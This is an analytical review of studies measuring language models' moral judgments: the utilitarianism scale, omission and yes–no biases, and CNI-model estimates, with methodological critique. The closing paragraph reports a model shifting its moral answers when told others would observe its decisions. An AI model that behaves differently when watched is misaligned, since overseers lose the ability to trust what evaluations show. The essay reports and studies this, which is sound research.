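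Larger models also scored lower than smaller ones in the same family. Llama 3 scored 5.49 with 8 billion parameters and 4.01 with 70 billion. Scores also fell with size in Yi, Mistral and Claude 3, and GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5. Marraffini and colleagues report the effect of size but leave it out of their headline. Only five of the 11 models with two usable scores scored significantly higher than people on impartial beneficence and significantly lower on instrumental harm: Gemma, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral.

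One possible reason is that small models are more likely to agree with any statement. Agreeing is the utilitarian answer on all nine statements, so a model that tends to agree will score higher on both parts of the scale. Reversing the numbers doesn't correct for this, because the model still has to rate its agreement. The two highest usable scores for instrumental harm did come from small models, Yi 6B and Mistral 7B. But Gemma had the highest score for impartial beneficence and still rejected instrumental harm, so a tendency to agree can't be the whole explanation.

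### Variable answers and repeated samples

The researchers discarded five of the 30 sets of ratings, four of which were for instrumental harm. They chose the cutoff by looking at a chart, but the gap was clear. The standard deviation was at most 1.85 in the sets they kept and at least 2.28 in those they dropped. The exclusions did not create the main finding, since three of the four discarded averages for instrumental harm were also below the human average.

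The discarded sets are harder to interpret. Marraffini and colleagues describe these models as contradicting themselves, such as by strongly agreeing with a statement and later strongly disagreeing with it. But they calculated the variation across all the replies about instrumental harm together. A model that always accepted collateral damage and always rejected torture would also show large variation, even though its answers were consistent and drew a distinction that many deontologists accept.

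Repeated sampling causes a different problem. To compare a model with people, the researchers treated its 240 replies about instrumental harm (or 300 about impartial beneficence) as separate observations. The 240 replies came from only 24 prompts (four statements in six versions), each used ten times. No reply influences the next, but ten replies to the same prompt mostly show how the model responds to that prompt. They are weak evidence of how it would respond to other wordings or other statements about harm.

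The number of independent observations matters for the models that scored closest to people. Claude 3 Opus averaged 2.97 on instrumental harm, 0.34 below people, with a standard deviation of 1.68. With 240 independent observations, the standard error is 1.68/√240, or about 0.11, and the gap is roughly three standard errors. With 24, it is 1.68/√24, or about 0.34, and the gap is only one standard error, which could easily be chance. The same problem applies to GPT-3.5's score of 3.03. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 1.53 is more than six standard errors below the human average even with 24 observations. So the claim that models reject instrumental harm more strongly than people holds for most of the models, but not for every model whose difference from people the study reports as significant.

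Marraffini and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on the choice of nine statements. GPT-4 generated 110 new ones in the same style, three experts in utilitarianism scored them, and 90 remained after corrections. Nine open models gave broadly similar ratings to the old and new sets. For example, Gemma's ratings went from 6.14 to 5.98 on impartial beneficence and from 2.42 to 2.68 on instrumental harm.

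The check is useful but rather lenient. It counted the two averages as similar if they were within one point of each other, and many of the gaps between models and people are smaller than that. Mistral 7B's score for impartial beneficence fell from 5.58 to 4.95 and still counted as similar. The nine models did not include GPT-4, Claude or Gemini. No people rated the new statements, so the new scores cannot be compared with a human average.

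### Whether the profile fits a moral theory

Marraffini and colleagues also claim that the models' scores match neither ordinary people nor any established moral theory, and they call the result an "artificial moral criteria". They represent each theory by the average scores of philosophers who said they held it. Those averages came from the 81 experts in the human study, only 11 of whom were act utilitarians. A model could fail to match the average of such a small group and still fit the theory.

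High impartial beneficence combined with low instrumental harm is a familiar moral view. Kahane and colleagues point out that someone can aim impartially at everyone's welfare while believing that moral rules forbid some ways of pursuing it. They note that Christian ethics usually demands self-sacrifice and universal love, and has clashed with utilitarianism mainly over harming people and breaking moral rules. A deontologist can also hold that the rich must give away most of their money and that nobody may torture the innocent.

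One statement on the scale does fit awkwardly with this view: "failing to help someone is just as wrong as actively harming them" makes it hard to explain why someone may not harm one person to help hundreds. But we can't tell from a model's average whether it accepts that statement. Gemma's average would still be 6.14 if it had rated the statement as low as 2.7 and given the other four the maximum of 7.

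The profile isn't rare among people either. Kahane and colleagues divided their 282 participants by whether they scored above or below the midpoint of 4 on each part of the scale. Sixty-seven were high on impartial beneficence and low on instrumental harm. The largest group, with 118 people, was low on both, and the researchers called its members "deontologists" for convenience. Eight of the 11 models with two usable scores fall in the first group, though Llama 3 70B only just does. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus fall in the second.

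Models reject instrumental harm more firmly than the average person, but most of their scores would not be unusual for an individual. GPT-4's score of 2.04 is about one human standard deviation below the average. Gemma's score for impartial beneficence is more unusual, at about two standard deviations above the human average.

These results don't show that the models hold a Christian or deontological theory. Kahane and colleagues designed the scale to measure how closely someone's views match utilitarianism, and they say it isn't meant to distinguish between the alternatives to it. A low score on both parts could come from a strict deontologist, from someone who cares only about their own family, or from a model that has learned to avoid endorsing anything extreme.

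### Newer models

Researchers have since used the scale on newer models, but mostly for other purposes. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) gave it to six models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, to study how group discussion changes their answers. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used its statements to give models, including GPT-5.2, a moral outlook before testing their political views. Neither purpose requires comparing a model's ordinary scores with people's. The scores in the table therefore describe models that are now at least two years old. The differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and between Gemini 1.0 Pro and 1.5 Pro, show how much scores can change from one model to the developer's next.

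*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on related attitudes, in which three models answered questions while playing particular people. When the researchers rewrote those characters to be antisocial, selfish and tolerant of harm, the models' answers on helpfulness towards others and aversion to harm could fall towards the human average but never fell below it.

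That result suggests that some newer models are still reluctant to endorse harm and that this reluctance is hard to remove with a prompt. It provides less evidence about impartial beneficence, because being helpful is a much weaker commitment than giving a stranger's welfare the same weight as one's own child's.

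## Preferring inaction and preferring to answer no

A model that refuses to push the stranger off the footbridge gives the deontological verdict. It also chooses to do nothing, and in most experiments it does so by answering "no". The refusal may come from an objection to killing, from a preference for inaction whatever the result, or just from a tendency to produce the word "no". The footbridge question can't distinguish these explanations, because all three predict the same reply.

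### The injured deer

Omission bias is a preference for inaction that persists even when inaction leads to the opposite outcome. Psychologists have studied it in people since about 1990, usually as a tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that ambiguity about a vaccine's risks made people more reluctant to vaccinate.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests models for omission bias with pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to put it down humanely. In the action frame, the friend will act only if the driver says to, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend euthanize the deer. In the omission frame, the friend will euthanize the deer unless stopped, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend.

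Answering "no" means doing nothing in both frames, but doing nothing leaves the deer suffering in the action frame and lets it die quickly in the omission frame. There are four possible pairs of answers to the two questions.

| Action frame | Omission frame | What happens to the deer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies quickly both times | Favours euthanasia |
| No | Yes | Goes on suffering both times | Opposes euthanasia |
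| No | No | Suffers, then dies when the default is reversed | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies, then suffers when the default is reversed | Action bias |

Only answering "no" to both questions counts as omission bias. A view about what should happen to the deer can explain one "yes" and one "no", in either order, because both answers favour the same outcome, but it can't explain two "no" answers.

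Omission bias also differs from following a moral rule, because a rule can require action. Lee and colleagues give the example of someone who has promised to repay an old debt to a relative but is now short of money. A duty to keep promises requires the person to start the repayment or, if a bank transfer is already scheduled, to let it go through. Someone with omission bias would do nothing in either case, breaking the promise in the first and keeping it in the second. For the same reason, the CNI model, a statistical method for analysing answers to dilemmas, estimates a general preference for inaction separately from sensitivity to moral norms.

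*CogBias* (2026) pairs omission bias with status quo bias, a preference for the current state of affairs. Ritov and Baron separated the two experimentally in 1992. They differ in the omission frame of the deer example, where doing nothing changes the current state because a living deer dies.

### Telling inaction apart from the word "no"

The deer test can't distinguish a model that prefers inaction from one that prefers to answer "no". Yes–no bias is a preference for one answer word regardless of what the answer means, and a model that always said "no" would score 100% for omission bias. To separate the two preferences, researchers need to add questions in which "yes" means doing nothing. The table adds two such questions to the original pair and shows how four kinds of respondent would answer.

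| Question | Prefers inaction | Prefers "no" | Favours euthanasia | Opposes euthanasia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend is waiting. Will you have your friend euthanize the deer? | No | No | Yes | No |
| The friend is about to act. Will you stop your friend? | No | No | No | Yes |
| The friend is waiting. Will you hold back from asking? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The friend is about to act. Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

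Someone who prefers inaction and someone who prefers "no" give the same answers to the two original questions and opposite answers to the two new ones. Lee and colleagues asked only the original kind of question, so their results may mix the two biases.

Rewording needs care because it can introduce a new bias. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), a multilingual study, found a preference for "no" in every combination of model and language when the questions were plain. Phrasing the questions negatively, as in "Won't you stop your friend?", reversed the preference in 19 of 48 combinations, so such questions would make poor controls.

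### People and models on the same dilemmas

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides the main comparison with people. In its first study, 285 people from a representative American sample and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 22 questions. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), 13 of the questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide or report unethical practices at work. The other nine were collective-action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought.

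In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. Dolan reports that the models did so whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. This counts against a purely deontological explanation, because respect for rules would explain inaction only where acting breaks one.

In the collective-action problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but some of this apparent altruism may also be a preference for inaction. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, which includes an interview with Cheung, reports that on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

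The second study, with 474 people, added logically equivalent rewordings of the dilemmas. The models again preferred inaction, and most of them also tended to answer "no", unlike the human participants. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was the exception.

404 Media illustrates this second bias with someone who is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. One question asks whether to leave the meeting to help, and the other asks whether to stay in the meeting rather than help. A model that answers "no" to both advises staying in response to the first question and leaving in response to the second. Staying is the default in both questions, so a preference for inaction can't explain the contradiction.

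For the third study, with 491 people, Cheung and colleagues adapted everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The models again showed both a bias toward inaction and a bias toward answering no. 404 Media reports that, on cases like these, reversing the wording of the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

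These studies are stronger evidence than most comparisons of models with people, because the researchers varied both the default and the wording and gave people the same questions. Their main weaknesses are that they used few dilemmas and older models. Models also don't always prefer inaction. Those that Barabadi and colleagues tested usually chose indirect harm instead. Cheung and colleagues trace both biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot, so changing that training may also change the biases.

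### How much of the reluctance is a preference for "no"

Newer models vary a great deal in their yes–no bias. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas, nearly all from the materials Cheung and colleagues used. Each dilemma had an option that served the greater good by breaking a moral rule or sacrificing someone. Huang asked the models whether they approved of one option and, separately, whether they opposed it.

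Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, showed the largest effect. It endorsed the greater-good option 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". Huang also varied the order of the two answer words in the prompt. About 70 of the 91 points came from the word "no" itself and 21 from "no" being listed last. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because only 43% of the planned sets of answers were complete enough to use. Turning on reasoning reduced the gap by 70 points.

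When Huang asked most of the same models to say in their own words what they would do, 97.5% of the replies committed to one of the two options. Neutrality is therefore probably not the main reason the models answer "no" to both questions, although someone who neither approves nor opposes could sensibly answer that way.

Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, favoured "yes" by 7 to 12 points, and GPT-5.4 mini favoured it by 11 to 19 points when it reasoned. Most of the 2024 models that Cheung and colleagues tested tended to answer "no", but not every current model does.

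Huang also found that the wording mattered most in dilemmas where a model was close to undecided. When a model leaned strongly towards one option, its answers to the two questions usually agreed. This makes a preference for "no" a less likely explanation for GPT-4o's refusal to push the stranger, which hardly varied across Himmelreich's four versions of the footbridge question. Such a preference more plausibly explains verdicts that change from one prompt to the next.

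The preference for "no" also appears outside Huang's dilemmas. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that replacing neutral options labelled A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203% in English. In all but one of the models, "no" also became more common when the question was reversed so that "no" expressed agreement.

But a bias toward answering "no" doesn't explain all reluctance to act. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked open models practical questions with known answers, such as whether using a humidifier is wise when a room is very dry. Of the 21 models that could be measured reliably, 18 said "yes" less often than "yes" was correct. The study then reversed the question for 16 models, asking for instance whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that answering "no" favored acting.

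For four of the 16 models, a preference for "no" explained nearly all of the apparent caution. The other 12 were still reluctant to act after Dong and colleagues accounted for that preference. The results show that both biases exist and that researchers have to check each model separately, but not how much each bias contributes in a dilemma, because the questions had no moral content. Three of the four models with the strong preference for "no" are from the Qwen3.5 family, and OMIT includes two models from that family.

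### Thirteen models on 218 pairs

OMIT covers many more situations than the 13 dilemmas of Cheung and colleagues. Lee and colleagues took 680 ambiguous moral scenarios from an earlier collection and had GPT-5 rewrite each as an action frame and an omission frame. GPT-4.1 mini then answered both frames as each of five moral philosophers: a utilitarian, a Kantian, an Aristotelian, an ethicist of care and a contractualist. Lee and colleagues kept the 218 scenarios in which at least one philosopher favoured one outcome in both frames and at least one other favoured the opposite outcome.

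The main study covers eight models, and an appendix adds five more. The models answered without role-playing as philosophers or explaining their answers. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in each category, and an asterisk marks each of the five additional models.

| Model | "No" to both (omission bias) | "Yes" to both (action bias) | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55 | 1 | 44 |
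| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 5 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45 | 2 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30 | 5 | 66 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27 | 8 | 64 |
| GLM-4.6* | 25 | 2 | 72 |
| DeepSeek Chat* | 22 | 2 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5* | 18 | <1 | 82 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17 | 1 | 82 |
| Grok 4.3* | 12 | 15 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 5 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 23 | 71 |
| GPT-4o* | 6 | 9 | 85 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that omission bias is pervasive, but some "no" pairs would occur without any preference for inaction. A model that picked randomly would answer "no" to both questions in a quarter of pairs and "yes" to both in another quarter. The difference between the two columns is therefore better evidence of a preference than the "no" column alone.

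By that measure, ten of the 13 models lean towards inaction. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 said "yes" to both slightly more often than "no" to both, and Gemini 2.0 Flash said "yes" to both almost four times as often as "no" to both. Gemini has one of the lowest rates of omission bias in the table, at 6%, but the outcome it favoured still changed with the default in 29% of scenarios, mostly because it chose to intervene both times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a much higher rate of omission bias but favoured the same outcome more often than Gemini did.

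In each family, the larger model had a lower rate of omission bias, by 38 percentage points for Llama, 25 for Gemma and 11 for Qwen. Lee and colleagues don't treat this as a general law, since models in a family can also differ in their training. Smaller models also agreed more with the statements on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Perhaps their answers depend more on the form of the question and don't reflect a particular preference for inaction.

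GPT-4o-mini's results fit that suggestion. It often answered "no" to both of OMIT's questions but mostly answered "yes" in Himmelreich's switch case, regardless of what "yes" meant there, so its preferred word seems to depend on the kind of question.

The rates also depend on how Lee and colleagues chose the scenarios. The eight main models averaged 30% on the 218 scenarios the researchers kept, about 17% on a random sample of all the valid scenarios and about 12% on a sample of those the researchers discarded. So the 30% rate applies to cases on which moral theories seem to disagree, rather than to moral questions in general. The higher rate on these cases agrees with Huang's finding that wording matters most when a model is undecided. OMIT had no human participants, so it can't show whether any of these rates is higher than a person's.

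### Stating a principle before answering

Lee and colleagues tried four prompts that might reduce omission bias. The first had the model think step by step before answering. The second had it state its moral position as a one-sentence principle, without the words "yes" or "no", and then apply the principle to the question. The other two had the model give a tentative answer, reconsider it, and then give a final answer. To reconsider, the model made the best case for the opposite answer in one prompt and imagined the situation with the default reversed in the other. The table shows averages for the eight main models.

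| Prompt | "No" to both (%) | "Yes" to both (%) | Same outcome both times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30 | 6 | 64 |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14 | 14 | 72 |
| State a principle, then answer | 21 | 11 | 68 |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40 | 5 | 54 |
| Answer, imagine the reversed default, answer again | 57 | 1 | 42 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the model writes first. An uncertain model that has to answer immediately may choose inaction and then justify that choice in its later reasoning. A model that starts with a principle settles on an outcome before answering, so the same principle leads to "yes" in one frame and "no" in the other.

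In one of their examples, a doctor learns that a colleague is illegally giving free medicine to poor patients. When Llama 3.1 70B answered immediately, it said "no" both to reporting the colleague and to withdrawing a report already prepared. When it reasoned step by step, it decided in both versions of the question that the patients' need for the medicine mattered most, and then said "no" to reporting and "yes" to withdrawing the report.

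The explanation is plausible for the two prompts that helped but incomplete for the two that didn't. If the models had only defended their first answers, the rate should have stayed near 30%. For it to reach 40%, some models must have switched from "yes" to "no", unless the longer prompt had already changed their first answers. Arguing against a "yes" means listing what could go wrong if one acts, and those arguments may have been especially likely to change the models' answers.

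Step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate in all eight models, while stating a principle lowered it in six. In Llama 3.1 8B, stating a principle raised the rate from 49% to 90%. Without that model, the average for stating a principle would be 11%, about the same as for step-by-step reasoning.

Lee and colleagues also examined the reasoning in 517 cases where a model first said "no" to both questions. After step-by-step reasoning, 270 of these cases became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 changed to "yes" to both. Language about principles or duties appeared in 61% of the cases that became consistent, 62% of those that changed to "yes" to both and 45% of those that stayed the same. Reasoning about principles thus seems to move models away from inaction without reliably making them consistent.

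### Whether omission bias is a mistake

Lee and colleagues describe a model that would let an operation go ahead if it was already scheduled but would not arrange the same operation for the same patient. This looks like a plain mistake, because the patient's condition and the risks are the same in both cases and only the scheduling differs.

In real life, though, a scheduled operation is evidence that a doctor has examined the patient and recommended it, so leaving it in place may mean deferring to someone who knows more. Likewise, the friend who is getting ready to euthanize the deer has presumably judged that it can't recover. Even if a prompt states the same facts in both frames, a model may draw different conclusions from them.

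Some deontologists could defend answering "no" to both questions because they hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it. In many dilemmas, both outcomes harm someone, so acting causes harm in both the action frame and the omission frame, while doing nothing only allows it. A person with this view might refuse to have the deer killed and also refuse to prolong its suffering by stopping the friend. The two answers would lead to different outcomes but follow from the same principle.

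OMIT's design leaves little room for this view. When Lee and colleagues chose the scenarios, they assumed that a philosopher who applied a theory consistently would favour the same outcome in both frames, which is true of a utilitarian but not necessarily of a deontologist. However, the researchers say their measure doesn't imply that action or inaction is morally better. A high rate shows that a model's answers don't follow from a preference between the outcomes, but not that the answers are wrong.

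The deontological defence can't justify both refusing to start repaying the debt and letting a scheduled repayment go through, because a duty to keep the promise requires the money to be paid in both cases. It also doesn't justify inaction regardless of the consequences, since someone can believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it and still act when enough is at stake.

It also fits poorly with how easily the models' answers changed. Gemma 3 12B answered "no" to both questions in 55% of scenarios when it responded immediately, 10% when it reasoned step by step, and 81% when it answered first and then argued the opposite. If a principle about causing and allowing harm guides the model's answers, its effect varies greatly with the prompt.

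Yes–no bias is harder to defend than omission bias. A moral theory can treat causing harm as importantly different from allowing it, but no plausible theory says someone on a call should stay when the question is whether to leave and leave when the question is whether to stay.

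## Weighing rules against consequences

A model that approves of pushing the stranger off the footbridge may give a lot of weight to the five lives or very little to the rule against killing, and its answer doesn't show which. Psychologists had the same problem with people, so they changed one feature of a dilemma, such as how much good the harmful act would do, and checked whether the verdict changed.

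### Process dissociation

*Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) used process dissociation, a method that compares two kinds of dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, a harmful act has the better outcome, so a utilitarian accepts it and a deontologist rejects it. In a congruent dilemma, a similar act does more harm than good, so both reject it. In an example from *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), torturing someone to stop a pipe bomb from exploding is an incongruent case, while torturing someone to stop a paint bomb is a congruent one.

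Each respondent gets two scores. *U* measures how much the outcome affects the answers, and *D* measures how much the prohibition on harm does:

*U* = rejection rate in congruent dilemmas − rejection rate in incongruent dilemmas

*D* = rejection rate in incongruent dilemmas ÷ (1 − *U*)

The formulas assume that a respondent judges by the outcome with probability *U*. If not, the respondent follows the prohibition with probability *D* and rejects the harm. Otherwise, the respondent accepts the harm. The rejection rate is therefore *U* + (1 − *U*)*D* in congruent dilemmas and (1 − *U*)*D* in incongruent ones. The difference between these rates is *U*, and dividing the incongruent rate by 1 − *U* gives *D*.

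Suppose Anna and Ben each accept 60% of the harmful acts in incongruent dilemmas. Under the usual scoring, they are equally utilitarian. But Anna rejects every harmful act in the congruent dilemmas, so her *U* is 0.6 and her *D* is 1. Ben accepts 60% of those acts too, so his *U* is 0 and his *D* is 0.4. He is as willing to accept torture to stop a paint bomb as to stop a pipe bomb. Real people fall somewhere in between, and the participants in *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* averaged 0.19 for *U* and 0.47 for *D*.

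Process dissociation can't distinguish a preference for inaction from deontology, because the harm in its dilemmas always comes from acting. Someone who always refuses to act gets a *U* of 0 and a *D* of 1, the same scores as a perfect deontologist. This is a serious drawback for testing language models, many of which lean towards inaction. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used the method, with ten dilemmas of each kind, to measure the moral inclinations of people rather than of language models.

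### The CNI model

The footbridge case can be reversed so that the rule requires action. A man is about to fall off the bridge, and his body would stop the trolley and save the five. A bystander could grab his arm. The deontological verdict is to grab him and the utilitarian verdict is to let him fall, so someone who simply prefers inaction will look like a deontologist in the original case and a utilitarian in this one.

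*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CNI model, which uses such reversals to estimate sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to moral norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*). Each scenario comes in four variants. In one example, which Gawronski and Ng reprint, the respondent runs a hospital in a developing country, and a foreign student volunteering there has caught a rare virus.

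| | Acting does more good than harm | Acting does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| **A norm forbids acting** | Give the student a drug that will kill her but stop a virus that is deadly to old people and children | Give her the same drug to stop a virus that causes stomach cramps |
| **A norm requires acting** | Take her out of quarantine for treatment that will save her life, at the risk of spreading a virus that causes stomach cramps | Take her out for the same treatment, at the risk of spreading a virus that is deadly to old people and children |

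The top left variant has the same structure as the trolley cases. The current set has 12 scenarios with four dilemmas each, 48 in total, all inspired by real events. One was the 2014 debate over whether to bring an American doctor with Ebola home from Liberia for treatment.

The CNI model represents answers as a tree with three branching points:

1. With probability *C*, the answer follows the consequences. The respondent acts if acting does more good than harm, and otherwise doesn't.
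2. If the consequences don't decide, then with probability *N* the answer follows the norm. The respondent acts if the norm requires it and refuses if the norm forbids it.
3. If neither decides, the respondent does nothing with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*.

Adding up the branches that end in action gives the probability of acting in each variant. The table applies the formulas to three imaginary respondents.

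| Variant | Probability of acting | *C* = 0.3, *N* = 0.5, *I* = 0.6 | *C* = 0, *N* = 0, *I* = 0.56 | *C* = 0.44, *N* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, more good than harm | *C* + (1−*C*)(1−*N*)(1−*I*) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Forbidden, more harm than good | (1−*C*)(1−*N*)(1−*I*) | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Required, more good than harm | *C* + (1−*C*)*N* + (1−*C*)(1−*N*)(1−*I*) | 0.79 | 0.44 | 1 |
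| Required, more harm than good | (1−*C*)*N* + (1−*C*)(1−*N*)(1−*I*) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

All three respondents would accept the sacrifice in 44% of trolley-type cases. But the one with *C* and *N* at 0 ignores both the norm and the consequences, while the one with *N* = 1 always follows either the norm or the consequences.

Researchers use software to find the values of *C*, *N* and *I* that come closest to reproducing the observed rates. There are four rates and only three unknowns, so the data can contradict the CNI model. The model implies that better consequences raise the rate of action by the same amount, *C*, whether the norm forbids acting or requires it. In the example with *C* = 0.3, the rate rises from 0.14 to 0.44 when the norm forbids acting and from 0.49 to 0.79 when the norm requires it.

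The norms in these dilemmas concern killing or saving a particular person, such as the infected student, whereas *C* reflects the total effect on everyone. *N* is therefore narrower than "respect for rules" and doesn't measure responses to norms about lying or breaking promises.

Measuring *C* and *N* separately can change a study's conclusions. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) told some people to think of reasons to justify their answers and others to go with their gut. In three experiments, thinking of reasons reliably raised *N* but had no consistent effect on *C*, which should have risen if deliberation makes people more utilitarian.

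In the first experiment, Ng and colleagues also scored the trolley-type dilemmas alone, as earlier researchers would have done, and found no significant effect. Under the formulas, a change in *N* may affect this score too little to be detected. For the respondent with *C* = 0.3, raising *N* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the rate of action in trolley-type dilemmas only from 0.44 to 0.41.

The wording of the question also affects moral judgments. Gawronski and Ng combined the studies that compared "Is it acceptable?" with "Would you do it?". People were less sensitive to norms when they said what they would do, but they also preferred inaction more strongly. In a trolley case these two effects can cancel out. Researchers who ask language models only one of these questions should be careful when comparing their results with studies that asked the other.

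### Objections to the CNI model

In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2021) object that the CNI model depends on "perverse" answers. An answer is perverse if the respondent acts when both the norm and the consequences favour inaction, or does nothing when both favour action. This dependence follows from the model's formulas, in which the two kinds of perverse answer have a combined rate of (1−*C*)(1−*N*) and *I* is the share of them that are inaction. In the example with *I* = 0.6, the rates are 0.14 for perverse action and 0.21 for perverse inaction, so inaction makes up 60% of the perverse answers. Someone who never answers perversely provides no information about *I*.

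Baron and Goodwin think perverse answers arise because the dilemmas are ambiguous about which norm applies or which outcome is worse. *Resolving the Limitations of the CNI Model in Moral Decision Making* (Feng and Liu, 2022) describes one such case, in which a surgeon could take organs from a comatose patient who will die anyway, for five people with unspecified "health problems". The harm is meant to outweigh the benefit, but a reader may reasonably suppose that anyone who needs a transplant is dangerously ill. That reader could sensibly accept the operation, judging that the benefit outweighs the harm. A trait such as psychopathy might also affect how people interpret the dilemmas, and so change the estimates without changing anyone's sensitivity to norms or consequences.

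Feng and Liu object mainly to the order of the branches. *N* applies only to answers that the consequences didn't determine, so they argue that the CNI model exaggerates sensitivity to norms. Their alternative, the CAN algorithm, averages simple differences between the four rates. It gives 0.35 for the example respondent whose *N* is 0.5. I don't think either number is a mistake. The consequences leave 70% of the answers undetermined, and the norm determines half of those, or 35% of all answers. But the two numbers aren't interchangeable, and *N* can rise in the CNI model merely because *C* has risen.

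The CAN algorithm also allows negative values. If someone acts more often when acting does more harm than good, their sensitivity to consequences is below zero, but the lowest estimate the CNI model allows is zero.

Gawronski and Ng reply that the three quantities describe patterns in people's answers, not steps in their thinking. They add that the CNI model has fitted the data adequately in all but a few studies, and that *C* and *N* are stable over time. When the same people took the test a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.81 for *C* and 0.84 for *N*, but only 0.41 for *I*. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody thinks about consequences, norms and inaction in a fixed order, but not to the complaint about ambiguity, because a stable misreading can produce a stable pattern. The low correlation for *I* would also be expected if only perverse answers carry information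 about it.

Another problem is that the CNI model assumes *C*, *N* and *I* have the same values in all four variants of a dilemma. *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments* (2023) tested this by letting participants skip a dilemma, and found violations of the assumption. A language model's non-answer resembles a skip. If a model refuses mainly in the variants that involve killing, forcing it to choose may distort all three estimates.

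### Language models on the CNI dilemmas

In *What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, Wu and Deng (2025) fitted the CNI model to answers from three open models: Qwen-1.5-14B, Llama3-8B and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered each of the 48 dilemmas ten times at temperature 0. The table gives the percentage of replies that accepted the act, followed by the three CNI estimates.

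| Model | Forbidden, more good | Forbidden, more harm | Required, more good | Required, more harm | *C* | *N* | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 0 | 0 | 42 | 58 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Llama3-8B | 9 | 8 | 75 | 58 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67 | 58 | 75 | 92 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In the trolley-type variant, DeepSeek-R1's answers mostly reflect a tendency to say "yes". It accepted 67% of the forbidden acts that would do more good than harm, but also 58% of those that would do more harm than good. Someone who compared it with the other two models on the first figure alone could mistake this tendency for a greater sensitivity to outcomes brought about by reasoning.

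In the same variant, Qwen accepted none of the forbidden acts, but it also rejected half of the acts that a norm requires, which a strict deontologist would have accepted. Its refusals therefore come partly from a preference for inaction, or for the word "no". The CNI model can't separate these two preferences when "yes" always means acting, as it did here.

Wu and Deng conclude that norms influence all three models and consequences don't. The evidence about norms is fairly strong for Qwen and Llama, which accepted far more of the required acts than of the forbidden ones. The evidence about consequences is weaker than the reported margins of about 0.1 suggest. Almost every rate in the study is a multiple of 1/12, and there were twelve scenarios, so the ten repetitions at temperature 0 added almost no information. If we count each dilemma once, the margin of error for *C* is roughly 0.2, so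 a modest sensitivity to consequences remains possible.

Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 also illustrate Feng and Liu's point about negative values. Averaged over forbidden and required acts, both chose to act slightly more often when acting did more harm. Feng and Liu's formula gives −0.08 for Qwen and −0.04 for DeepSeek-R1, while the CNI model gives zero for both, though differences this small could easily be due to chance.

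In some prompts, Wu and Deng also told the models that other people would see their decisions. Qwen's *N* fell from 0.50 to 0.33, which the researchers describe as less alignment with moral norms under observation. The drop amounts to four fewer acceptances among 24 dilemmas in which a norm required action.

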